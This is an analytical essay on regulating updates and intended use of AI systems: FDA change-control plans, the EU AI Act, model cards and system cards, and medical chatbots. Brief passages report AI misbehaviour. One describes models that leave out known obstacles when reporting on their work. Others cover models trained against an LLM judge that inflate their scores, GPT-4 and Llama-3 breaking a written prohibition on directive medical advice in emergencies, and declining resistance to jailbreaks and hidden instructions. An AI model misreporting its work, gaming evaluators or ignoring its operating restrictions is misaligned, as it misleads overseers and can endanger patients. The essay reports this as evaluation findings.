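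A manufacturer has to follow the protocol for a planned change, even if another method gives good results. In a second version of the ventilator example, the company retrains the software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, meaning the method for deciding the correct answer in each case. The FDA requires a new submission because the company did not follow the protocol, even though the change is on the list. Departing from a plan can make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, therefore advise companies to design the protocol first and then carry out each change exactly as planned.

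### An update made under a real plan

Fibresolve, from the US company IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's first update under that plan.

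The update went beyond retraining. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second image model and also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can forcibly breathe out). When that information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

Under the plan, sensitivity had to be above 30% and specificity above 80%, and neither could be more than 10 percentage points worse than in version 1, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Version 2 met these requirements when the company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. It identified 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188 for version 1.

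These differences are too small to show that version 2 is better. Under the plan, an update that performed slightly worse than version 1 could also have passed. A regulator may reasonably accept this, because small differences between versions are often due to chance, but a doctor who hears about a new version will probably assume it has improved.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. No patient was in both the training and the test data, though the company already knew how version 1 had performed on this group. The overall result does not show that both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still well preserved. The additional information therefore did not help with early disease, which is the hardest to detect.

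Pass marks are harder to set for software that produces text, because many answers may be acceptable. Developers sometimes use another language model as a judge to score the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency suggested that manufacturers could rerun a modified device's benchmarks, and asked how to evaluate a machine supervisor. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that when a judge has selected an update, the manufacturer should also document an independent clinical evaluation. A model trained to score well with a judge may learn to raise its scores without giving better answers. The paper acknowledges that the medical evidence for this is early and that much of it comes from preprints.

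### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. US manufacturers made 17 of them.

Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to put the plans into practice. Timing probably contributed too, because the FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 4, 2024, so nearly all of these companies must have prepared their submissions using only a draft. The figure also covers only one year, and the total number of AI devices authorised in the United States had passed 1,500 by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*.

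The number of plans does not show what they allow, since one might permit a yearly retraining while another, like Fibresolve's, permits a new model and new kinds of data. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the pass marks, which would let outsiders compare plans. But the summaries often omit even basic facts. Only 49 of the 168 gave both sensitivity and specificity, and without those figures a reader cannot tell how much an update has changed a device's performance.

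### The AI Act's test for a substantial modification

The United States leaves these decisions to the regulator for each sector, whereas the European Union's AI Act sets one test for all high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For a medical device, this often involves an outside body. A system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new assessment.

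Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system goes on sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. An unplanned change that does neither is not a substantial modification, regardless of how much work it took.

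Suppose the maker of the X-ray program retrains it without having planned to, and sensitivity rises from 88% to 94%. The purpose is the same, so under the AI Act the need for fresh review depends on whether the change affects compliance. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to declare a level of accuracy in the instructions for use, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, but the Act does not prescribe how to measure it. A fall below the declared level would clearly affect compliance. A rise above it is harder to classify, since the program still meets that level. The US rule is stricter because it also covers significant improvements. A European provider would still have to check the other requirements. For example, if the new training data left out some groups of patients, the retraining could affect compliance even though average accuracy had risen.

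Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation for the original assessment. This arrangement closely resembles a PCCP. The FDA's guidance is much more detailed about what a plan should contain, including the questions a manufacturer should answer about its test data.

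Both approaches involve approving a version that does not exist yet, but *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that a test of one trained model describes only that model, and the next one trained by the same method may perform differently. The paper therefore interprets the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system as a property of the training method. In the X-ray example, the manufacturer would have to show what its method usually produces, which takes more than one good result. Neither the Act nor the FDA explicitly asks for a training method's failure rate. The FDA partly makes up for this by requiring every new version to pass its tests before release.

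Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail. A third party also becomes the provider if it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital might buy software for sorting old X-rays in a research archive and adapt it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Even if the software barely changed, the hospital would now be responsible for showing that it was suitable for emergency care.

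### European device law and the delayed duties

AI devices in Europe also come under the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own term, "significant change". *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that an update to an AI device may count as a significant change under the Regulation and a substantial modification under the AI Act, and so lead to a new conformity assessment. Because of the cost and paperwork, many manufacturers sell devices whose models do not change.

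The term matters especially for older devices, certified under the directives that preceded the Regulation. During a transition period, manufacturers may keep selling these devices without a new certificate if they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. Before making such a change, a manufacturer has to bring the device under the current rules. This gives manufacturers of older AI products a strong reason not to change them, even when retraining would help patients. A slow decline in accuracy does not trigger this test, because the manufacturer has not changed the device.

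In June 2025, European device officials and the EU's AI Board issued joint guidance that treats the two laws as complementary. A manufacturer can combine the documentation and assessment that the laws require instead of going through two separate procedures. The laws' tests for changes still differ, so a manufacturer has to consider each change under both.

As of December 2026, only device law matters for this decision. The AI Act's high-risk duties and its test for substantial modification do not yet bind the maker of an AI medical device. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a 2026 amendment means the Act's accuracy duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The maker can prepare a list of planned changes for the AI Act, but the exemption in Article 43(4) does not yet help it.

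The European Commission has proposed adding PCCPs to the Medical Device Regulation itself. A manufacturer would submit the plan with its application and could then make the listed changes without a new authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* supports this only in part, because the plans would cover only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and manufacturers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate changes that early.

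### Abilities that nobody predicted

The FDA's example of the intensive-care monitor that learned to predict instability shows this limit. The manufacturer's retraining plan contained no methods for analysing or testing predictions of a future state, so it could not cover the new claim.

A broader plan, such as one that allowed "any other clinically useful finding", would not have avoided the problem. A plan has to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and nobody can set a pass mark for an unknown ability. For a prediction, the manufacturer would have to decide how many minutes of warning are useful, how many false warnings nurses can tolerate, and what they should do with a patient who still looks stable. It could hardly decide these things before it knew that the software could predict anything.

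A plan could still allow the manufacturer to release the retrained model without the new claim, provided that the model met the agreed performance criteria and the alarm worked as before. The model in this example apparently did not qualify, despite its potentially valuable new ability, because the plan required significantly fewer false alarms and the model's false alarm rate was the same as the old one's.

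The AI Act would probably lead to a similar result. The update would not count as a substantial modification just because the new ability was unforeseen. If the manufacturer kept the old purpose and the system still met the requirements, it could leave the ability unused without a new assessment. Offering predictions to hospitals would change the intended purpose. Leaving an unused ability unassessed is tolerable for a patient monitor because its makers control what it shows to users, and an ability that never reaches the screen or the alarm can do little harm.

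Someone also has to discover the ability. The FDA asks manufacturers to check parts of a device that an update might unintentionally affect, and to monitor its performance after release. These checks mostly test whether known functions have gotten worse. In the monitor example, the planned tests measured alarms at the onset of instability, and the manufacturer simply "noticed" that the model could now predict it.

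## What model cards say about intended use, and what happens to them after an update

Outside medicine and other regulated fields, most AI models have no regulator-approved label. The nearest equivalent is the model card, which includes a statement of intended use. That statement could help people notice when an update has given a model a new purpose, but only if it is exact enough for an update to conflict with it and somebody rereads it when the model changes.

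### The card as first proposed

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model they release. Researchers had recently found serious errors in commercial systems, such as face recognition that worked worse on darker-skinned women, but only after those systems were in use. Buyers had little information about which uses a model was suited to.

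The proposed card has nine sections. They cover the model's basic details, its intended use, the factors that affect its performance (such as who is in a photograph and which camera took it), the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

A model card's section on intended use has fields for primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the uses that belong there as easily confused with the intended ones or closely related to them. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles, the intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to photos and describing pictures to blind people. A customer could easily start using the program to detect emotions, but the card rules that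 out on the grounds that the people who labelled the images judged only how a face looked.

The intended use also determines much of the rest of the card. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to choose metrics and test groups that suit that use. If a model is for one workplace, its developer should test it on people like those who work there, and on harder cases such as children and the elderly. The old results would therefore have gaps if the model were given a new purpose. The FDA asks for different evidence when a device gets a new use for the same reason.

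Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to update the card with every release and explain how the new version differed from earlier ones. Their example is TOXICITY, a program that scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Its makers worked on the bias, and by version 5 the results were much more even. The card shows both sets of results under a single statement of intended use. The program is meant to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, but not to moderate by itself.

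In this example, performance improved and the purpose stayed the same. The paper does not explain how a developer would recognise an improvement that changed the purpose. It also assumes that a "careful review" has already found that the model's benefits outweigh its risks, but does not specify what should prompt a repeat of that review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they recommend outside audits as well.

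Still, the model card format would have suited the X-ray program from the earlier sections. After retraining the program, its manufacturer would update the version number and the results. If the program began accepting images from another brand of machine, the manufacturer would also revise the section on factors. It would rewrite the intended use only if the program went from sorting scans to diagnosing patients. An edit to the intended use would be a workable trigger for fresh review of this product, because such edits would be rare and each would call for a different kind of evidence.

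### How the statement of purpose thinned out

Mitchell and colleagues let developers define a model's uses as broadly or narrowly as they liked. Developers of general-purpose models define those uses very broadly, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces its three models as the flagship (Sol), "a capable lower-cost option" (Terra), and the fastest and cheapest to run (Luna). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as models for "the most daunting technical challenges", which defines their purpose by difficulty without limiting the subject. In pre-release testing, their work ranged from designing three working electronic devices to solving two open problems in black hole physics.

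Even when a model card keeps the original fields, their meaning can change. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), which has a language model write the card, keeps all three. But its instructions for the field on primary uses also include explaining what the model can do. If an update gives a model a new ability, a writer who follows these instructions will list it as an intended use, although nobody has decided that the model is for that.

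Much of the information meant for a model card's intended-use field now appears in other documents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, describes uses that range from reading PDFs to operating robots, and refers readers to the system card for safety results. The purpose and the evidence are therefore in separate documents, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had put them together on a page or two.

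Usage policies, in which a company lists what its customers may not do, now cover part of what used to go in a model card's out-of-scope field. In its tests on disallowed content, OpenAI counts an answer as unsafe if it breaks the relevant company policy. The policy determines which uses are unwanted, and the card reports how well the model follows it. This is useful to anyone worried about misuse, but a policy against harmful uses does not replace a warning about innocent uses that the developer has not tested. The smile detector's card, for example, warns against using the model to detect emotions because the results would be unreliable, which a policy against harassment or gore would not cover.

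Developers have no definite purpose to guide their choice of tests, so they test for many kinds of harm. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models for problems including dangerous knowledge, unsafe answers, accidental deletion of users' data and obedience to hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files. It also tested how well they handle clinicians' work. Sol scored 60.5 on that test, compared with 51.8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A device manufacturer would have to relate a gain like that to an intended use, but the system card reports it as one result among many.

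OpenAI's document titles fit this pattern. In autumn 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents: three system cards, three addenda to earlier cards, one "update", and one "model card". The model card was for a classifier with a single job, looking for child sexual abuse material in images.

### What developers test again

A model card can show how much review an update received, even when the card's statement of purpose is too vague to trigger a fresh review. Readers need to know which tests the developer repeated, which results or safeguards it carried over from an earlier model, and why.

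For GPT-5.6, released on July 9, 2026, OpenAI reused many older tests but changed several of them. It merged the tests for hate and harassment into one. When it checked whether the models overwrite users' work, it left out the extra cautionary prompts that had helped earlier models. It also scored older models using their latest versions, and it warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. These changes are reasonable, but they mean that readers can't measure improvement by comparing scores from different cards. In one test of resistance to hidden instructions, Sol scored 0.910 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.697. OpenAI gives no score on that test for GPT-5.5, the model in between, so the published scores don't show how much of the gain came with this release.

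In another test, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted how many of the new replies broke the rules. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, while bad answers on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk. It ran this test only on Sol, saying it was still extending the method to other models. Like a device maker's letter to file, the passage records a change, a measurement and a reason for going ahead, but it is public.

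When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it explained more clearly what it had repeated and what it had kept. It reassessed the two new models against its capability thresholds and, based on the results, kept the safeguards it had described in July. It tested their capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit, but ran the ordinary safety tests at the lowest settings, which most people use. It also added tests of how the models treat users under 18.

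A developer may also sell the same trained model in a more powerful setting. OpenAI (2026) treated most of its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra parallel computation on each request. It tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk. The reasoning is sound as far as training goes, since OpenAI had not retrained the model. But more computation per answer can also raise ability, so the reliability of this approach depends heavily on which tests OpenAI chose to repeat.

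Anthropic used a different argument for Claude Opus 5 in July. Its *System Card* (2026) calls the model an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but bases the case for its safety partly on a comparison with the stronger Fable 5. Anthropic had already found that Fable 5 posed a very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions). Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and its own tests showed no new worrying tendencies. But a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task, so the argument works only if the developer also checks the abilities that matter most.

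*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the model that Anthropic tested in November and offers as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major cards in detail, found no meaningful differences in the training section and describes the alignment risk update as a "delta", a statement of what had changed since the previous assessment. For biology, though, Anthropic had new evidence from teams of experts who used the model on research tasks. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the update, because Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1, not Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next biology threshold.

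Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have led to the opposite one. The card presents the new evidence and the decision, but readers cannot check how Anthropic got from one to the other.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days later, OpenAI grouped many of its tests by the threshold decision they supported and put others under "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which results could have changed the outcome. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the repeated tests found several changes. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. On most alignment tests, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak,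 or trick into giving forbidden help, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

The decline in jailbreak resistance is a good reason to repeat old tests after an upgrade. OpenAI had no new purpose to announce, and it could have missed the decline if it had reused the earlier results.

### Cards, addenda and specialised models

For some releases, OpenAI adds to an existing card. *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, covers GPT-5.2 and describes its safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader who wants the details has to go back to both earlier cards. In October 2026, OpenAI published an update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the 7th and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on the 26th. Its index also lists an addendum for a Luna update dated the 29th, which gives Luna two documented updates within about three weeks.

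An addendum can involve a lot of testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, includes tests on jailbreaks, hidden instructions, mental health, false statements and users under 18. It also tests whether the model resists a planted temptation while it works on difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes many of the same kinds of test, as well as tests of whether the models obey restrictions. Where OpenAI has not changed the tests, readers can compare the models' behaviour across releases.

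OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model with a narrower purpose, work in the life sciences. OpenAI tested how useful the model was in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. It also tested the model on related knowledge that could be dangerous, including virology and how coronaviruses enter cells, and assessed its cyber and self-improvement abilities. It limited access to users it trusts. If a medical device became a specialist tool, the FDA would probably want evidence specific to the new use. OpenAI gathered such evidence without a regulator's rule about intended use, and published it as an addendum. GPT-6 Cyber got its own system card, so whether a document is called an addendum or a system card is evidently a poor guide to how new the purpose is or how thorough the review was.

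### Change logs and late additions

Developers use change logs both to correct mistakes in a model card and to update it when the product changes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and listed the first revisions two days later. It corrected the model's name on some figures, changed the effort level given for the best result on one test, and switched to American spelling. The same list includes a change to the safeguards on using the model to develop frontier AI. That entry concerns what the product will do, but a reader could easily miss it among the spelling corrections.

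Revisions can also change how readers should interpret a test. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on September 9 to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also expanded on the tests' limits, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A customer who had been reassured by the results in the first version would have had good reason to look at them again.

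A developer may publish new evidence about a model long after releasing it. On August 3, 25 days after releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI added tests in which another model, GPT-Red, searches for ways to make the GPT-5.6 models follow hostile instructions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an update to ChatGPT's default model, made on October 3 of that year and meant to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. It published the addendum on October 27, when people had already been using the updated model for 24 days. A device manufacturer that expected a change to affect safety this much would normally have to file before selling the new version.

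These four cases come from two companies and are too few to show how up to date model cards generally are. In each case, though, the developer added or corrected something in the card between two and 25 days after release, which a reader relying on the original version would have missed.

### The FDA's example card

Model cards also appear in device regulation. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance issued for comment on January 7, 2025, includes an example model card in one appendix. Another appendix has an example 510(k) summary, the public account of a manufacturer's submission, with a model card inside it. The draft does not require manufacturers to write a card, because it is marked "Not for Implementation" and even a final version would only make recommendations.

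A card could still make these summaries more useful, since Almarie and colleagues found that most do not report both sensitivity and specificity. If manufacturers filled in a standard card, a hospital could more easily compare an updated program with the version the FDA reviewed.

If the manufacturer of the X-ray program changed the statement of use in its card from "sorts scans" to "diagnoses a collapsed lung", the edit would also be evidence of a new intended use under the device regulation. The obligation to file would come from that regulation, which applies whether or not there is a card.

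The FDA's draft also calls each distinct purpose of a product a "function," which may be only part of the product's intended use. The feeding-tube program with the added detector for collapsed lungs has two functions, and its manufacturer could describe and test each separately. Developers of general-purpose models could do the same for the uses they promote, such as finding software flaws or answering clinicians' questions, but this would not help with uses they had not thought of.

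### What would make a card a trigger

A model card records what the developer has decided the model is for. If the developer updates the model but not the card, the format doesn't require anyone to reconsider that decision. Any such requirement has to come from elsewhere, such as company policy or a law like California's, which requires transparency reports from frontier developers.

Given such an obligation, even a short card could be useful if its author stated what would make it out of date. The card for TOXICITY already rules out fully automated moderation. The developers could add that they will review the model again before offering it for that purpose, or if they learn that a customer lets it delete comments without a human check. For a general-purpose model, the conditions would have to refer mostly to abilities, safeguards and access, because almost any update fits the stated purpose.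 Someone would also have to check each new version against those conditions before its release, while a bad result can still delay it.

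## When users find a purpose the maker disclaims

Many people ask general-purpose chatbots for medical advice, although the developers usually say the chatbots are not for that. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. Health care providers are also increasingly adopting them for clinical decisions, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions*. The models keep getting better at clinical tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and their developers do not have to announce a new purpose.

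Under US law, a product is a medical device only if someone intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A chatbot that nobody intends for medicine needs no 510(k) clearance, so it has no cleared version to compare an update with. The FDA's tests for changes to a device therefore don't apply, however good the chatbot's medical answers become.

### How the law infers a maker's intent

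A maker cannot settle the question just by printing a disclaimer. The current text of 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken remarks, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. If a company's label rules out medical use but its sales staff recommend the product for diagnosis, the agency can go by what they told customers.

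The FDA revised this rule in 2021, along with a parallel rule for drugs. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* compares the old and new wording of the drug rule. Previously, the maker's expressions determined its intent, though the circumstances of distribution could also show it. Now expressions are one kind of evidence among several, and the rule mentions "design or composition".

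Makers often know that customers use their products for other purposes, and that knowledge can also count as evidence of intended use. But if the FDA has authorised a device or exempted it from filing, the agency may not infer a new intended use solely from the maker's knowledge that health care providers use the device that way. Doctors are generally free to use an authorised device for other purposes. If knowledge alone were enough, a doctor's choice could give the maker a new intended use, and a duty to file, even if the maker had done nothing. *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market Demand* (2022), from the advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, argues that sales and distribution data showing demand for an unapproved use are also insufficient by themselves, and cites the FDA's comments on the rule in support.

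The limit would protect the maker of the hypothetical X-ray program if it learned that radiologists were skimming the scans its program had not flagged. It fits chatbots much less well, because a general-purpose chatbot is not an authorised or exempt device and a patient who consults it at home is not a health care provider. The FDA is therefore freer to use a chatbot developer's knowledge against it. It is doubtful that knowledge alone would be enough, because the rule still depends on what the developer intends. A company can know that people ask its chatbot about chest pain, as they do about recipes and tax returns, without intending it for medical use.

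Other companies can give the same model a medical purpose. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes health applications built on language models, some already on sale, that advise both professionals and laypeople. Under 801.4, a seller that intends a product for a different use has to supply labeling for that use. If a start-up sells a symptom checker built on a general model, the FDA can judge the start-up by its own claims, even if the model's developer disclaims medical use.

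### What the models do when told not to act as a device

A test of function would depend on a model's answers, regardless of the disclaimer. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) ran such a test on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. They therefore instructed it only to support a health care professional with information or recommendations, and not to replace or direct that person's judgment. A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

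In each of five clinical settings, the researchers asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose). Finally they tried a "desperate intern" request, in which the user begged for help and claimed not to know what to do. They ran every sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each type of request. They then repeated the whole test with a longer prompt containing 48 examples copied from FDA guidance.

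| Share of answers resembling a device's | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models could follow the rules when nothing was urgent, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer about preventive care and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies they often broke the rules, and the 48 examples did not improve the overall rates. GPT-4 had broken the rules in all 25 emergency answers before the intern's plea, so no one needed to trick it.

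Some of the advice was suitable only for trained staff, such as giving clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, and some was what a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with their own examples, which include Llama-3's recommendations of aspirin for an opioid overdose and a severe allergic reaction, neither of which aspirin treats.

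The study covers two models that are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. It is still good evidence that a written restriction does not reliably limit what a model does, because the restriction was in the prompt itself, where it should have more effect than a disclaimer on a website. The results do not show that either developer intended its model for emergencies, and the test under US law is what the developer intended.

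### What the January 2026 guidances leave outside review

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support and on general wellness products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first. FDA commissioner Martin Makary presented the revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

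FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on January 29, interprets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. Software is not a device if its maker intends it to meet all four:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
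- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray program fails on the first criterion, however accurate it is. A language model that suggests treatments to a doctor could pass. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said such software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the doctor to review the basis for its advice.

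The main change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. The FDA considers a single answer too directive to meet the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This covers, for example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA still wants to oversee it, because the doctor may have no time to check the reasoning. The emergency answers that Weissman and colleagues collected would probably fail the criteria for the same reason.

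None of this exempts a chatbot that advises patients. The FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, though the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. One of its examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from a meal's carbohydrates, a blood glucose reading and planned exercise. A general-purpose chatbot can do the same calculation if the patient types in the numbers. It stays outside review because its maker does not offer it for that purpose. A consumer chatbot therefore depends on its disclaimer far more than a doctor's tool does.

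The other guidance, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle. Congress has excluded lifestyle software unrelated to disease from the definition of a device. The FDA also does not enforce device requirements on other low-risk products, such as one that encourages exercise to help people live well with diabetes. The 2026 version adds wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without piercing the skin. The maker must offer the readings solely for wellness and validate any values that resemble those doctors use.

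The limits depend heavily on wording. A resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute is an accepted threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. At a town hall on the guidance, FDA staff said a wellness product may alert its wearer at that threshold and suggest seeing a doctor, but may not display the threshold, name the condition, or use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal. A regulated heart monitor could take the same measurement and sound an alert at the same point.

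The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, and that developers and consumers cannot always tell whether it covers these products. A conversation with a wellness chatbot can start with sleep advice and turn, one question later, to whether the user has sleep apnoea.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

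The FDA checked a wellness disclaimer against what the product did in its dispute with WHOOP, which makes screenless fitness bands. WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates users' blood pressure daily. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that the company met FDA officials twice in May 2025 and wrote to them on June 2 to explain why it did not consider the feature a medical device.

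The FDA was not persuaded, and on July 14 it sent a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), objecting that WHOOP was selling the blood pressure feature without clearance or approval. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025). On that view, no disclaimer could have helped. Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance* concludes that the FDA thought the function itself required clearance or approval, however WHOOP described it.

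Some of WHOOP's claims went beyond wellness, however. The FDA also objected to its promise of "medical grade" insights, National Law Review reports, and the "MG" in the name of its new band, the WHOOP MG, stood for "medical grade". The agency could therefore have made much of its case from the advertising alone.

In August WHOOP refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). Some lawyers thought the agency had gone too far. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called its approach aggressive and noted that weeks earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a congressional committee he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* said that WHOOP or another company might argue that the First Amendment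 protects truthful wellness claims.

The January 2026 guidance then undercut the FDA's broadest argument, that measuring blood pressure is inherently diagnostic. One of the guidance's examples is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help users assess activity and recovery. The FDA accepts this as a wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no claim that implies medical use. Under the earlier argument, the wristband would be a regulated device. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the change as a step back from the position in the warning letter.

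The FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. Its letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), cites changes the company had made to both the feature and its labeling. Both sides had made concessions, although SGB Media called the outcome a win for WHOOP. The letter does not establish that the 2025 version was lawful. The agency also continues to regulate blood pressure devices that are not solely for wellness, and on January 23 it published draft guidance on the clinical evidence it expects for cuffless ones.

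### Chatbots offered for health

WHOOP could change one feature and the wording around it, but a general-purpose chatbot has no separate medical feature for the FDA to single out. The agency has stronger grounds to act when a developer releases a product specifically for health. Martin and Peile (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center and a Harvard law student, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device. They say its intended use "encompasses symptom-based diagnosis and referral" and that the FDA should be obliged to intervene.

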